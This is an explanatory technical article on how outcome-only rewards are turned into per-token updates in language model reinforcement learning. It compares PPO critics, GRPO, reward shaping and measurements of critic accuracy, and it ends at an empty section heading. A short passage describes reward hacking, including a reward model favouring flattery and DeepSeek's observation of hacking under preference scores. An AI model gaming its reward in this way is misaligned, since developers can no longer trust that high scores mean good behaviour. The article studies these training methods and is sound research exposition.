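# Outcome-only rewards and misattributed credit in language model training

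## How one score at the end becomes a push on every token

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, once a model can already predict text and imitate sample answers. Usually the model writes a complete response, one score judges the result, and an algorithm uses that score to push the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response up or down. Scoring only the result is called outcome supervision. The main alternative, process supervision, scores the steps that lead to the result.

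To turn one score into a push on every token, the algorithm needs a rule for how much each token or step contributed, which is the problem of credit assignment. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, attribute the problem to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward, and in language models the delay has grown. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts the length of a response at about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. A model working as an agent, calling tools and reading the results over dozens of turns, routinely produces a run of more than 100,000 tokens that still gets one score. Credit is misattributed when the push on a token does not match that token's effect on the score, and this can make the model more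 likely to produce text that did not contribute to the reward.

### Tokens and scores

A language model generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the prompt and the text so far (together, the prefix), draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it. It repeats this until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the standard reinforcement learning terms: the prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Appending a token has only one possible result, so in a plain response all the randomness comes from the model's draws. The reward is typically zero at every token except the last.

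When an answer can be checked, a program supplies the score. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and returned 1 or 0. For code, it ran the submission against test cases. Responses that kept their reasoning inside designated tags received a second reward with the same weight. Neither reward measured whether the reasoning trace, the working before the final answer, was sound.

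Many requests have no checkable answer. For these, developers train a second network, called a reward model, on pairs of responses in which one is preferred to the other. It learns to give any new response a score, which is still a single number at the end. In the early work, people supplied the preferences, which gave the method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback. DeepSeek used one of its own earlier models to judge helpfulness and kept 66,000 pairs. Its helpfulness score was based only on the final summary, while a separate safety score covered the whole response, including the reasoning.

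### The policy gradient

Training needs to know which change in the model's weights would raise the expected score. The score comes from outside the model, and there is no way to differentiate a checker. But the expected score is a sum over all possible responses of probability times score, and the probabilities do depend on the weights. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Putting these together gives the policy gradient:

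$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected score, R for the score of the sampled response, and π(a_t | s_t) for the probability of token a_t after prefix s_t. In practice, the algorithm samples responses. For each token in them, it moves the weights in the direction that makes that token more probable after its prefix, by an amount proportional to the response's score. Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, compares the procedure to teaching a pupil by marking only the final answer, not the working.

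In this raw form, scores of 0 and 1 can only push tokens up or leave them alone. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, a number that represents the expected score. As long as the baseline does not depend on the next token, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged and can make individual estimates much less noisy. The score minus the baseline is the token's advantage, which multiplies that token's term in the gradient. Training then raises the log-probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

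Let V(s) be the value of a prefix s, meaning the expected final score if the current model completes the response from there. The ideal choice of advantage for a token, called its true advantage, is the change in value when the token is added, V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where s_t is the prefix before the token and s_{t+1} is the prefix that includes it. A token that doesn't change the chance of success has a true advantage of zero. Schulman and colleagues note that this choice gives almost the lowest possible variance. However, V is unknown, and the algorithms in common use differ mainly in what they use in its place.

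### PPO and its critic

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO at OpenAI, for simulated robots and Atari games. One part of it limits the size of each update. PPO reuses every batch of samples for several updates, and it tracks the ratio ρ_t between a token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling. The objective for each token is

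$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

where Â_t is the estimated advantage. With ε at 0.2, the setting that did best in the original robot tests, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing further once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and a token with a negative advantage nothing once it has fallen by 20 percent. Clipping restrains the push. The advantage still decides its direction and, within the limits, its strength.

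The advantage comes from a critic, a second network that takes a prefix and outputs a value estimate, and is typically about as large as the policy. Training reduces the squared error between that estimate and the response's final score, (V_φ(s_t) − R)². For a given prefix, predicting the average score minimises this error, so the critic would converge on the true V with enough data and capacity, though how close real critics come has to be measured.

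Generalized advantage estimation, the method of the 2015 paper, turns value estimates into advantages. With no discount for delay, which is the common choice for language models, define the step δ_t as V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) for every token but the last, and as R − V(s_T) for the last token, T. Then

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T$$

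The setting lambda runs from 0 to 1. At lambda = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving R − V(s_t), the actual score minus what the critic expected before the token. At lambda = 0, only the first term remains, which is the change in the critic's estimate across the token.

At lambda = 1, the gradient is right on average however poor the critic is, but it is noisy because R also depends on how every later token happened to be sampled. Setting lambda = 0 removes most of that noise, but any error in the critic then passes straight into the advantage. Schulman and colleagues considered this bias more dangerous than the noise, because more data reduces noise but not bias.

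Values of λ between 0 and 1 rely on the critic more than they seem to. The actual score enters the advantage of token t with weight λ^(T−t). At λ = 0.95, which *DeepSeek-R1* gives as the default in most open-source PPO code, that weight is 0.6 percent for a token 100 places before the end and practically nothing for one 1,000 places before it. So early in a long reasoning trace, the critic's estimates determine the push almost entirely. Some recent recipes therefore raise λ as responses lengthen. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that sets λ to 1 − 1/(αH) for a response of H tokens. With α at 1.5, the actual score keeps a weight of about 0.51 even at the start of a long response.

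### GRPO and the group average

GRPO does without the critic. The model answers the same prompt G times (16 in DeepSeek's case), and the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The group mean serves as the baseline by estimating V at the start, the value of the bare prompt. GRPO has no estimate for any later prefix, so every token in the response gets the same advantage, as Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. They also note that when all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which otherwise gives some prompts more weight than others. Other details of these formulas affect how long responses grow.

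GRPO is attractive partly because dropping the critic saves memory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, counts three sets of model weights in memory for PPO (the policy, a reference copy and the critic) and two for GRPO. DeepSeek also doubted that a critic could predict the final score partway through a long reasoning trace, because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. In DeepSeek's comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at lambda = 0.95 and came close to it at lambda = 1. Poor intermediate estimates from the critic would explain this, though it was one test on one fairly small model.

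### One correct response, credited three ways

Suppose a model solves a certain problem half the time. In one attempt it writes a useful setup, an irrelevant aside and a finish with the correct answer, so the score is 1. The true value is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the setup and still 0.8 after the aside. For simplicity, assume that each part is a single token and that the critic estimates these values exactly.

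| Part | True value before it | PPO, lambda = 1 | PPO, lambda = 0 | GRPO, before division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Aside | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Finish | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Only lambda = 0 reproduces the true advantages, with the aside getting 0. At lambda = 1, the aside gets 0.2 only because the finish after it went well. In GRPO, if half the group is correct, the group mean is 0.5 and every part gets 0.5. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is also 0.5, raises each part's advantage to 1.

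Suppose the same setup and aside are followed by a botched finish, and the response scores 0. At lambda = 1, the setup gets −0.5 and the aside −0.8. GRPO gives −0.5 to all three parts, even though the setup had improved the odds. At lambda = 0, the setup gets 0.3, the aside gets 0, and only the finish is penalized, at −0.8. A value of 0.8 means that four finishes in five succeed, so at lambda = 1 the aside gets 0.2 four times for every −0.8. These average to zero, so the aside's push in any single response is noise.

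The clean column depends on the critic being perfect. If the critic put the value after the aside at 0.9 instead of 0.8, then at lambda = 0 the aside would get an advantage of 0.1 every time it appeared, whether or not the answer was right, and more sampling would not average out this error. At lambda = 1, the same mistake would not change the aside's advantage.

### Three faults that look alike

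An unwanted habit in a trained model may have one of three different causes, and each needs a different fix. People often blame "the reward" in general.

The score itself may be wrong, for example because test cases miss a bug or a reward model scores flattery above accuracy. Fixing this requires a better scorer. Exact credit assignment doesn't help and may even do harm, because it credits precisely the text that earned the undeserved score. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, is a problem of this kind. DeepSeek found that longer training on preference-based scores could lead to reward hacking, and used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage.

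The score can also be right while the credit goes to the wrong text, as when the answer is correct but the update also reinforces an aside that did not contribute to it. In principle, one can measure this error by comparing the algorithm's advantage with an estimate of what a piece of text contributed. Zhang shows that if an experimenter restores the same state, continues once with the original piece and once with a substitute, and handles everything afterwards in the same way, the average difference in score is an unbiased estimate of the original's contribution relative to the substitute. To reduce the error, one can estimate the advantage better, average over more samples, or score the individual steps.

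The remaining possibility is that the score and the credit were both right, but the behaviour spread to other situations. Suppose the useful setup was restating the problem, which helped and was credited correctly. The update changes weights that the model uses for all its text, so restating may also become more common in replies to a simple greeting, where it never earned a higher score. Better credit assignment on the mathematics problems would not prevent this, but training or testing on a wider range of situations might catch it.

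Counting how often a habit appears doesn't show whether it helps the model reach correct answers or merely occurs alongside them. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the reasoning traces. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to re-examine its work. That is plausible, but the word could also have become more frequent just because it tended to appear in traces with correct answers.

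### Which training recipes still use a critic

PPO with a critic became the standard method after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it for the general-purpose model described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), then for R1. Attempts to replicate R1 have used both methods. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these attempts, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, TinyZero and SimpleRL-Zero as trained with PPO, and Skywork-OR1, Light-R1 and DeepScaleR as trained with GRPO.

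Yang and colleagues find that critic-free methods now dominate, and Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics, citing memory use, simplicity and unreliable value estimates. Both statements are about published recipes, which come mostly from developers who also release their weights.

The clearest exception of 2026 is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 750 billion parameters. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, report that their critic-based method, SAO, was used to train it on agent tasks. They left GRPO because attempts at an agent task vary greatly in length, and by the time the slowest attempt in a group finishes, the policy has changed. SAO samples one response per prompt, so it has no group to average over and needs a critic. It updates the critic twice for every policy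 update, keeps part of the critic's network frozen, and uses the length-dependent lambda with α set to 1.5.

On a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, SAO scored 97.3 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 93.5 percent for GRPO with the same clipping rule. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, SAO scored 29.8 percent and GRPO scored 27.0 percent. A variant that replaced the critic with a running mean of recent scores for each prompt scored well below SAO, which suggests that the critic accounts for part of the gain.

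Early in training, an uncalibrated critic distorts the advantages. Hou and colleagues addressed this by pretraining the critic extensively, and *Li²SAO* (2026) treats the errors of an uncalibrated critic as its central problem. *SPO++* (2026) has no critic, but it lists several other recent methods that learn values, including VAPO, SAPO and BPCO. *FlashREINFORCE* (November 2026) also has no critic and uses one response per prompt, so whether that setting needs a critic is in dispute.

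Neither PPO nor GRPO wins outright in the broadest comparison so far. Wei and colleagues did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models, and varied the number of responses per update. With few responses, PPO generally scored higher, by up to 5.9 points on tasks in which an agent works at a computer's command line. On those tasks, PPO matched a GRPO run with four times the batch size while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 responses per update, the two methods tied on the same tasks and GRPO used less compute. The language models were small, each command-line setting was trained only once, and the critics had access to reference answers or hidden tests, which a plain PPO critic does not.

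In the same study's simulated control tasks, PPO at lambda = 1, where the critic supplies only a baseline, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with the length-dependent lambda at α = 1.5. The second setting also uses the critic's estimates for later steps, though only lightly, and this made almost no difference to the score.

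## What the mathematics says about when credit goes wrong

GRPO reinforces the wrong turns in a correct response, but it also makes them less likely when they occur in failed attempts, where they are more common. The first effect is the basis of a common objection to outcome supervision. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, raised it in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), saying that when an attempt at a mathematics problem reaches the right answer, "every single token gets upweighted". He called the problem noise, and under certain conditions the errors in credit are only noise.

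### Why irrelevant text gets no push on average

Take one prefix s and all the tokens a that the model might write next. Let Q(s, a) be the expected final score once the model has added token a, and let b be any baseline that does not depend on which token it draws. Averaging the push over the draw, and over everything the model writes afterwards, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]=\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\;-\;b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)$$

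The last term is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the derivative of a constant is zero. Schulman and colleagues prove this for a baseline built from any earlier states and actions. Since b doesn't change the average push, we can set it to V(s), which makes the average push the same as the true advantages would produce. If every available token leads to the same expected score, the average push is zero.

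The draw works like a randomized experiment. Once the prefix is fixed, only chance decides which token comes next, so no hidden factor can both favour a token and separately raise the score. Any difference in average score between tokens at that prefix is therefore caused by the tokens. Zhang gives an example without this protection, in which a hidden coin flip determines an agent's action and every recorded run succeeds. The records are equally consistent with the action raising the expected score by one half and with the action lowering it by one half. A model that learns from its own random draws avoids this problem, but one that learns from records of other people's actions may not, because those people may have known things the text leaves out.

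This is why the aside's pushes in the three-part example average zero at lambda = 1. They are +0.2 in four cases out of five and −0.8 in the fifth. If a wrong turn in the same place cut the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4, it would get +0.2 in 40 percent of cases and −0.8 in 60 percent. The average would be −0.4, its true advantage, so training would discourage the wrong turn even though every success that contains it pushes it up.

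GRPO gives the aside a positive average advantage, but the expected change to the aside's logit (the raw number behind its probability) is still zero. Before division by the group's standard deviation, the advantage is +0.5 in 80 percent of cases and −0.5 in 20 percent, an average of +0.3, because the response was already ahead of the group average when the aside began. Anything else the model might have written at that point also gets +0.3 on average. Suppose the model writes the aside 40 percent of the time and otherwise goes straight to the finish. Writing the aside raises its logit in proportion to 0.6 times the advantage, and skipping it lowers the logit in proportion to 0.4 times the advantage. The average change is therefore proportional to 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3, which is zero.

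All of this concerns the probability of a token after a given prefix, but a habit can still become more frequent overall. If the useful setup tends to lead into asides, reinforcing the setup produces more asides, even though the asides themselves received no credit. The Price equation from evolutionary biology describes this kind of growth.

### Random drift from few samples

Results that hold on average over many samples can fail in a single update, which uses few. Suppose 8 of the 16 responses in a GRPO group are correct, and 4 of the 16 begin with a phrase that has no effect on the score. In 28 percent of such groups, at least three of the four responses with the phrase are correct by chance, and the update promotes the phrase. In another 28 percent, at least three are incorrect, and the update discourages it. In the rest, two are correct and two are incorrect, so the pushes cancel. *Outcome-Grounded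 Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) contains a general version of this argument, in which a token with no influence on the reward still gets a varying push because the other tokens make the score vary.

Longer responses make this worse. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a response's true advantages add up to its score minus the value of the bare prompt, since the intermediate values cancel. For a problem that the model solves half the time, this total is +0.5 or −0.5, so its square is 0.25. True advantages at different tokens are uncorrelated, so their average squares also add up to 0.25, however long the response is. GRPO gives every token +0.5 or −0.5, so each token adds 0.25 to the sum of squares, which reaches 2,500 for a response of 10,000 tokens.

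If the gradients of different tokens are similar in size and uncorrelated, the variance of the update grows in proportion to the length of the response. A response ten times as long then needs ten times as many samples for the same precision. Li and colleagues make a similar assumption in their variance calculation, but they rely on the result only for the direction of the effect and not its size, because the gradients of different tokens are correlated.

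Over many updates, these random pushes accumulate. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model them with the Wright–Fisher process, which population geneticists use for the random drift of genes. Two correct solutions to a problem earn the same score, so in their model GRPO leaves the ratio between them unchanged on average. Each batch disturbs the ratio at random, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Nothing restores the old balance, so a few solutions eventually dominate.

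*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) gives a similar result for a simplified choice between several equally good options and one bad one. Without a penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO and the plain policy gradient both end up choosing a single good option almost every time if the bad option's probability is below one half.

Larger batches slow the drift, but they can't bring back a solution that the model no longer samples. They also don't remove a systematic effect that favors common answers. In an ordinary gradient step on separate logits, the expected change in an answer's logit is proportional to its probability times its true advantage, so while wrong answers remain, the more common of two equally good answers gains more. The model of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar uses a different kind of step, which removes this effect for GRPO.

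### Bias from a wrong critic

Suppose the critic gives values of 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after the setup and 0.9 after the aside, when the true values are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. With lambda = 0, the setup in a correct response gets an advantage of 0.1, the aside 0.3 and the finish 0.1, so most of the credit goes to the aside, which contributed nothing. The aside also gets 0.3 when the answer is wrong. If the critic's estimate stays at 0.6 when the model skips the aside, skipping gets an advantage of 0, and training steadily makes the aside more likely.

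At lambda = 1, the same critic does no systematic harm. The aside gets +0.4 in the 80 percent of cases that succeed and −0.6 in the 20 percent that fail, an average of +0.2. Skipping the aside also gets +0.2 on average, so the two cancel, as they do in GRPO. The critic's error only adds noise, raising the average squared advantage of the aside from 0.16 with the exact critic to 0.20.

Between these extremes, the bias depends on how long the critic's error lasts. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.3 too high from the aside onwards and returns to the correct value k tokens later. The correction enters the aside's advantage with weight λ^k, which leaves a bias of 0.3 × (1 − λ^k). At λ = 0.95, the bias is only 0.015 if the correction comes at the next token, but 0.298 if it comes 100 tokens later, so even a λ this close to 1 removes almost none of the bias from an error that lasts a paragraph.

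Schulman and colleagues warn that biased gradients can lead training to a policy that is not even a local optimum. But their experiments show that some bias can be worth accepting. A simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with lambda between 0.96 and 0.99, and when it had to learn to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. More data reduces this bias only if it makes the critic more accurate, and the accuracy of critics for language models has to be measured.

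Even at lambda = 1, a critic can cause problems if it has already trained on the responses it evaluates. Its estimate for a prefix then depends on what came afterwards, which the derivation does not allow. In the extreme case where the critic has memorized every outcome, all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. Schulman and colleagues avoid this by computing the policy update with the critic as it was before it trained on those responses.

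### Spread through shared parameters

The calculations so far treat each prefix as if it had its own adjustable probabilities. In a language model they share weights. When the algorithm pushes token a′ after prefix s′ with advantage Â′, the log-probability of token a after prefix s changes, to a first approximation, in proportion to

$$\hat{A}'\;\nabla\log\pi(a'\mid s')\cdot\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

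The dot product is large when the probabilities of the two tokens depend on the weights in similar ways, so an aside can become more common because it resembles a digression that helped on another problem. The aside doesn't affect the score, so its own updates average to zero and don't reverse the change.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) provides evidence that training on some questions affects a model's answers to others. In its experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers a model gave in eight attempts at a question, even on questions that the trained models had not solved. With a group-average baseline, a question on which every attempt fails gives no learning signal, so the lost variety there would have to come from updates on other questions. Over the whole of training, the models also solved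 fewer of the training questions than the base model did through repeated sampling alone.

Rewards for correct answers do not limit such side effects. According to a theorem in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), a model can drift any distance from its original language and still earn the maximum expected reward. The paper cautions that the reward permits drift but does not necessarily cause it, and cites work in which reinforcement learning favoured solutions close to the starting model. It hypothesises that drift occurs as a model discovers new behaviour on unfamiliar tasks.

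Adding prompts on which the habit lowers the score can fix this fault, because the habit has a negative true advantage on those prompts. Sampling more responses to the same prompts does not fix it. Many training recipes also penalize departures from the original model, but Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out that the penalty discourages useful departures too.

### Clipping and normalization

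The zero-average result depends on the upward and downward pushes offsetting each other, and clipping removes some of them. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because no probability has changed yet. On later updates with the same batch and ε = 0.2, clipping stops the upward pushes on a token that started with a probability of 0.01 once it passes 0.012. A token that started at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its upward pushes, but it does stop its downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. This biases the update towards text that was already common, and larger batches do not remove the bias.

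Some recipes therefore set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower limit. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) uses this asymmetric clipping to preserve stronger upward pushes. In its experiments, the variety of the model's text first collapsed and later recovered, whereas it stayed low with a simpler method. The recipe also included a reward for novelty and a bonus for spreading probability over many options, so the recovery can't be attributed to clipping alone.

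GRPO's division by the standard deviation does less damage. *ResT* (2025) proves that dividing by the true standard deviation only rescales the gradient for a prompt. In practice, GRPO estimates the standard deviation from a small group of attempts, which introduces errors that vanish as the group grows. Even dividing by the exact value changes how much weight each prompt gets: a single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.9, while a success in a half-correct group gets 1. The gradient summed over prompts therefore no longer follows the gradient of the average score. A token that affects no score still gets zero credit on average, because it doesn't affect the normalized scores either.

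The original GRPO divides by the length of the response, which introduces a bias because an aside makes the response longer. After a good setup, the average advantage is +0.3 with or without the aside, but each token in the longer response gets a smaller push, so training favors leaving the aside out. After a poor setup, the average advantage is negative, so each token in the longer response gets a smaller penalty, and training favors the aside. More samples would not correct either effect.

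### Redistributing the final score

One remedy is to split the final score across the steps of the response, but this can change what training aims for. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of extra reward that avoids this. Each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each move from s to s′ adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over a whole response, these additions sum to the last potential minus the first. If all finished responses have the same potential, every response to a prompt gets the same total extra reward, so the best policy remains the best. According to the paper, no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and some well-known failures of reward shaping came from other forms.

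PPO computes its advantages with generalized advantage estimation. Schulman and colleagues show that this method amounts to potential-based shaping, with the critic's estimate as the potential, followed by discounting later shaped rewards by a factor of λ per token. The shaping adds no bias, even if the potential is wrong. The bias comes from the discount, because the critic's overestimate at the aside counts in full while its later correction counts only in part.

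In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) replace the final score with rewards for individual steps, instead of adding rewards to it. They train a network to predict the score from the sequence so far, and they reward each step by the change in the prediction. They prove that the best policies stay the same as long as the step rewards add up to the original score. Ideally, each step's reward equals the change in expected score that the step causes. The expected future reward is then zero after every step, and learning reduces to averaging immediate rewards. RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, and it improved PPO's results on Atari games.

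The predictor can still credit the wrong step. If a later state already contains everything an earlier action achieved, the predictor may rely on the later state and give the earlier action no credit. In a reasoning trace, a sentence that restates a result could receive the credit that belongs to the step that found it.

The guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged is also limited, because more than one policy can be best. Two policies that always reach the right answer get the same score, even if one of them adds an aside to every response. The theorems do not rank one above the other or establish which one a training run of limited length will reach.

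*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides a reward model's score among tokens according to attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the model draws on each token. Chan, Sun and colleagues report faster and more stable training, and argue that these token rewards are potential-based. However, their potential depends on the finished response, and the 1999 theorem does not cover such potentials for sampled text. A simpler justification is that the token rewards always add up to a fixed multiple of the original score, so the ranking of complete responses does not change. Attention is also a questionable measure of credit, since a reward model may draw heavily on a token that did nothing to raise the score.

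*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to RUDDER for reasoning traces that needs no separate predictor. It cuts a trace into segments and measures, after each one, the probability the model assigns to a reference answer and a reference solution. A segment's share of the reward depends on how much it raises these probabilities. The method needs no extra generated text, but it undervalues valid solutions that differ from the reference. *RREDCoT* acknowledges that the estimates could be meaningless when there are several very different solutions.

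In the main test, on a model with 4 billion parameters, RREDCoT beat GRPO on four of five benchmarks. It scored 90.8 percent against GRPO's 85.0 on AIME 2024, but 58.3 against 60.0 on AIME 2025. Each of these two tests has 30 questions, so the larger gap amounts to less than two questions. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO.

Under the policy gradient, dividing by a constant, as Dr. GRPO does, only rescales the update and leaves the best policy unchanged. GRPO's division by response length changes the relative weight of long and short responses, which can change the best policy. Ielanskyi and colleagues instead write that Dr. GRPO changes the best policy, and they defend GRPO's division on the grounds that the portions of credit given to a response's tokens add up to 1. Such portions preserve the objective if each token also gets credit for the portions that come after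 it, but GRPO gives each token only its own equal share.

The method in *OPPO* keeps a running estimate of the chance of success. It compares how probable each token is when the model can see the correct answer and when it cannot, and uses the ratio to update the odds. If the chance of success is 0.5 and the token is four times as likely on the way to success as on the way to failure, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 and the chance rises to 0.8, which gives the token an advantage of 0.3. Li and colleagues report gains of up to 6 points over GRPO and two related methods, with larger gains on longer responses. Before training on these advantages, however, they give each one the sign of the response's overall result. A useful setup in a failed response therefore can't get a positive advantage, even when the method has estimated its value correctly.

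## How accurate learned value estimates are

A PPO critic predicts, partway through a response, how likely the final answer is to be right. In October 2026, *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues) compared such predictions with the model's measured chances of success. The critic was no better than chance at telling whether those chances had just risen or fallen. PPO's lambda parameter determines whether such errors bias training or only make it noisier, but the size of the errors has to be measured, and those measurements also contain errors.

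### Measuring value by restarting

These studies compare learned value estimates with estimates from restarts. A researcher cuts a response at some point, feeds the prompt and the text before the cut back into the model, and lets it finish K times. The share of correct finishes is an unbiased estimate of that prefix's value. Repeating this at a later cut and subtracting the earlier value from the later one estimates how much the text in between helped or hurt. Some developers also use restart estimates as labels for training models that score steps.

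Precision depends on K, the number of restarts. For a prefix with a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.25 with 4 restarts, 0.044 with 128 and 0.031 with 256. The estimated difference between two such prefixes has a standard error of about 0.06 at 128 restarts each. The method therefore detects a fatal mistake easily but can miss the effect of an ordinary sentence. The estimates hold only for the model that wrote the completions, so researchers have to repeat the work as training changes the model.

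This takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 64 problems and restarted 128 times from each of nine points in every response. That required almost 590,000 completions for one model at one stage of training, and 5.9 million for the two models and five stages they compared. If the restart points are evenly spaced at a fixed distance, the compute grows roughly with the square of the response length, because a longer response has more restart points and more text left to generate after each.

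Restarting an agent takes even more compute, because the restart has to restore the agent's surroundings as well as its text. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) describes an agent that repairs simulated computer networks. Each restart rebuilds the network, puts the faults back and replays the recorded actions. Valuing every action in 30 runs this way would take 114,520 resumed episodes and an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours.

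Even for plain text, a restart does not return the model to exactly the same state. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token. When it reads the same text back in, it computes those results in a different order, and rounding slightly changes the next probabilities. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect at tokens where the model had a close second choice. He estimated each token's credit as its success rate minus the runner-up's, and recorded whether the credit was positive, negative or zero. In the main test, with four finishes for each option, that result differed for 15 percent of the tokens when he resumed twice from the stored results, and for 34 percent when he fed the text back in.

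Most of these changes were to or from zero. The errors averaged out to about zero, so they should do little harm to a critic's average accuracy over thousands of points, but they matter for methods that pick out individual tokens as decisive. Software that does the arithmetic in the same order every time removed the disagreement completely.

### The direction of value changes

Wang and colleagues trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems scored right or wrong. At five checkpoints during training, they tested whether the critic's estimate and the restart estimate moved in the same direction from one cut to the next. The directions matched 50.34 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last.

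In one example, the model correctly derived sin²x = 0 but then wrote that the only solution was x = 0, which is false because x = π also works. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992, or 127 fewer correct finishes with 128 restarts from each point, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. In another response, a correct counting step raised the chance of success by 0.43, but the critic predicted a fall.

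Noise in the reference pulls measured accuracy towards 50 percent, so critics could be more accurate than they appear. To limit this effect, Wang and colleagues left out intervals with no measured change, and in a second count they kept only changes larger than one standard error. In a separate comparison that kept the policy fixed while the critics trained, standard critics scored 50.5 to 50.7 percent on the first count and just over 51 percent on the second. Noise in the reference is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores, although many chance differences still exceed one standard error. The test also measures change over a tenth of a response at a time, so it could miss a rise and fall within that span.

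### A critic that adds up log-odds

A standard critic estimates the value of each prefix separately, and nothing in its design concerns the change from one prefix to the next. Wang and colleagues redesigned it around the same update that Li and colleagues use in OPPO, where each token multiplies the odds of success by a ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}=\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}+\log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{P(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

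A token that is four times as likely in responses that go on to succeed as in those that go on to fail adds 1.39 to the log-odds of success, which raises a value of 0.8 to 0.94. The new critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability. It trains on the same final scores as before, with no restarts or step labels. Each token's number affects every later estimate in the response, so training uses all of them to correct it. The numbers may still not match the true log-ratios, because many sets of numbers could fit the final scores about equally well.

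With the policy fixed and the same loss function for both critics, direction accuracy was 50.70 percent for the standard critic (95 percent confidence interval 49.3 to 52.1) and 52.71 percent for the new design (51.7 to 53.8). The intervals overlap slightly. In full training runs, the gap was wider, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints, partly because the standard critic got worse.

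The effect on test scores was much larger. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose 7.0 points over PPO on a 4-billion-parameter model (from 34.6 to 41.6) and 8.4 points on an 8-billion-parameter model (from 37.5 to 45.9). PPO was a fairly weak baseline here. GRPO scored about a point higher than PPO on both models, so the gains over GRPO were 6.2 and 7.4 points.

### What could explain the gains

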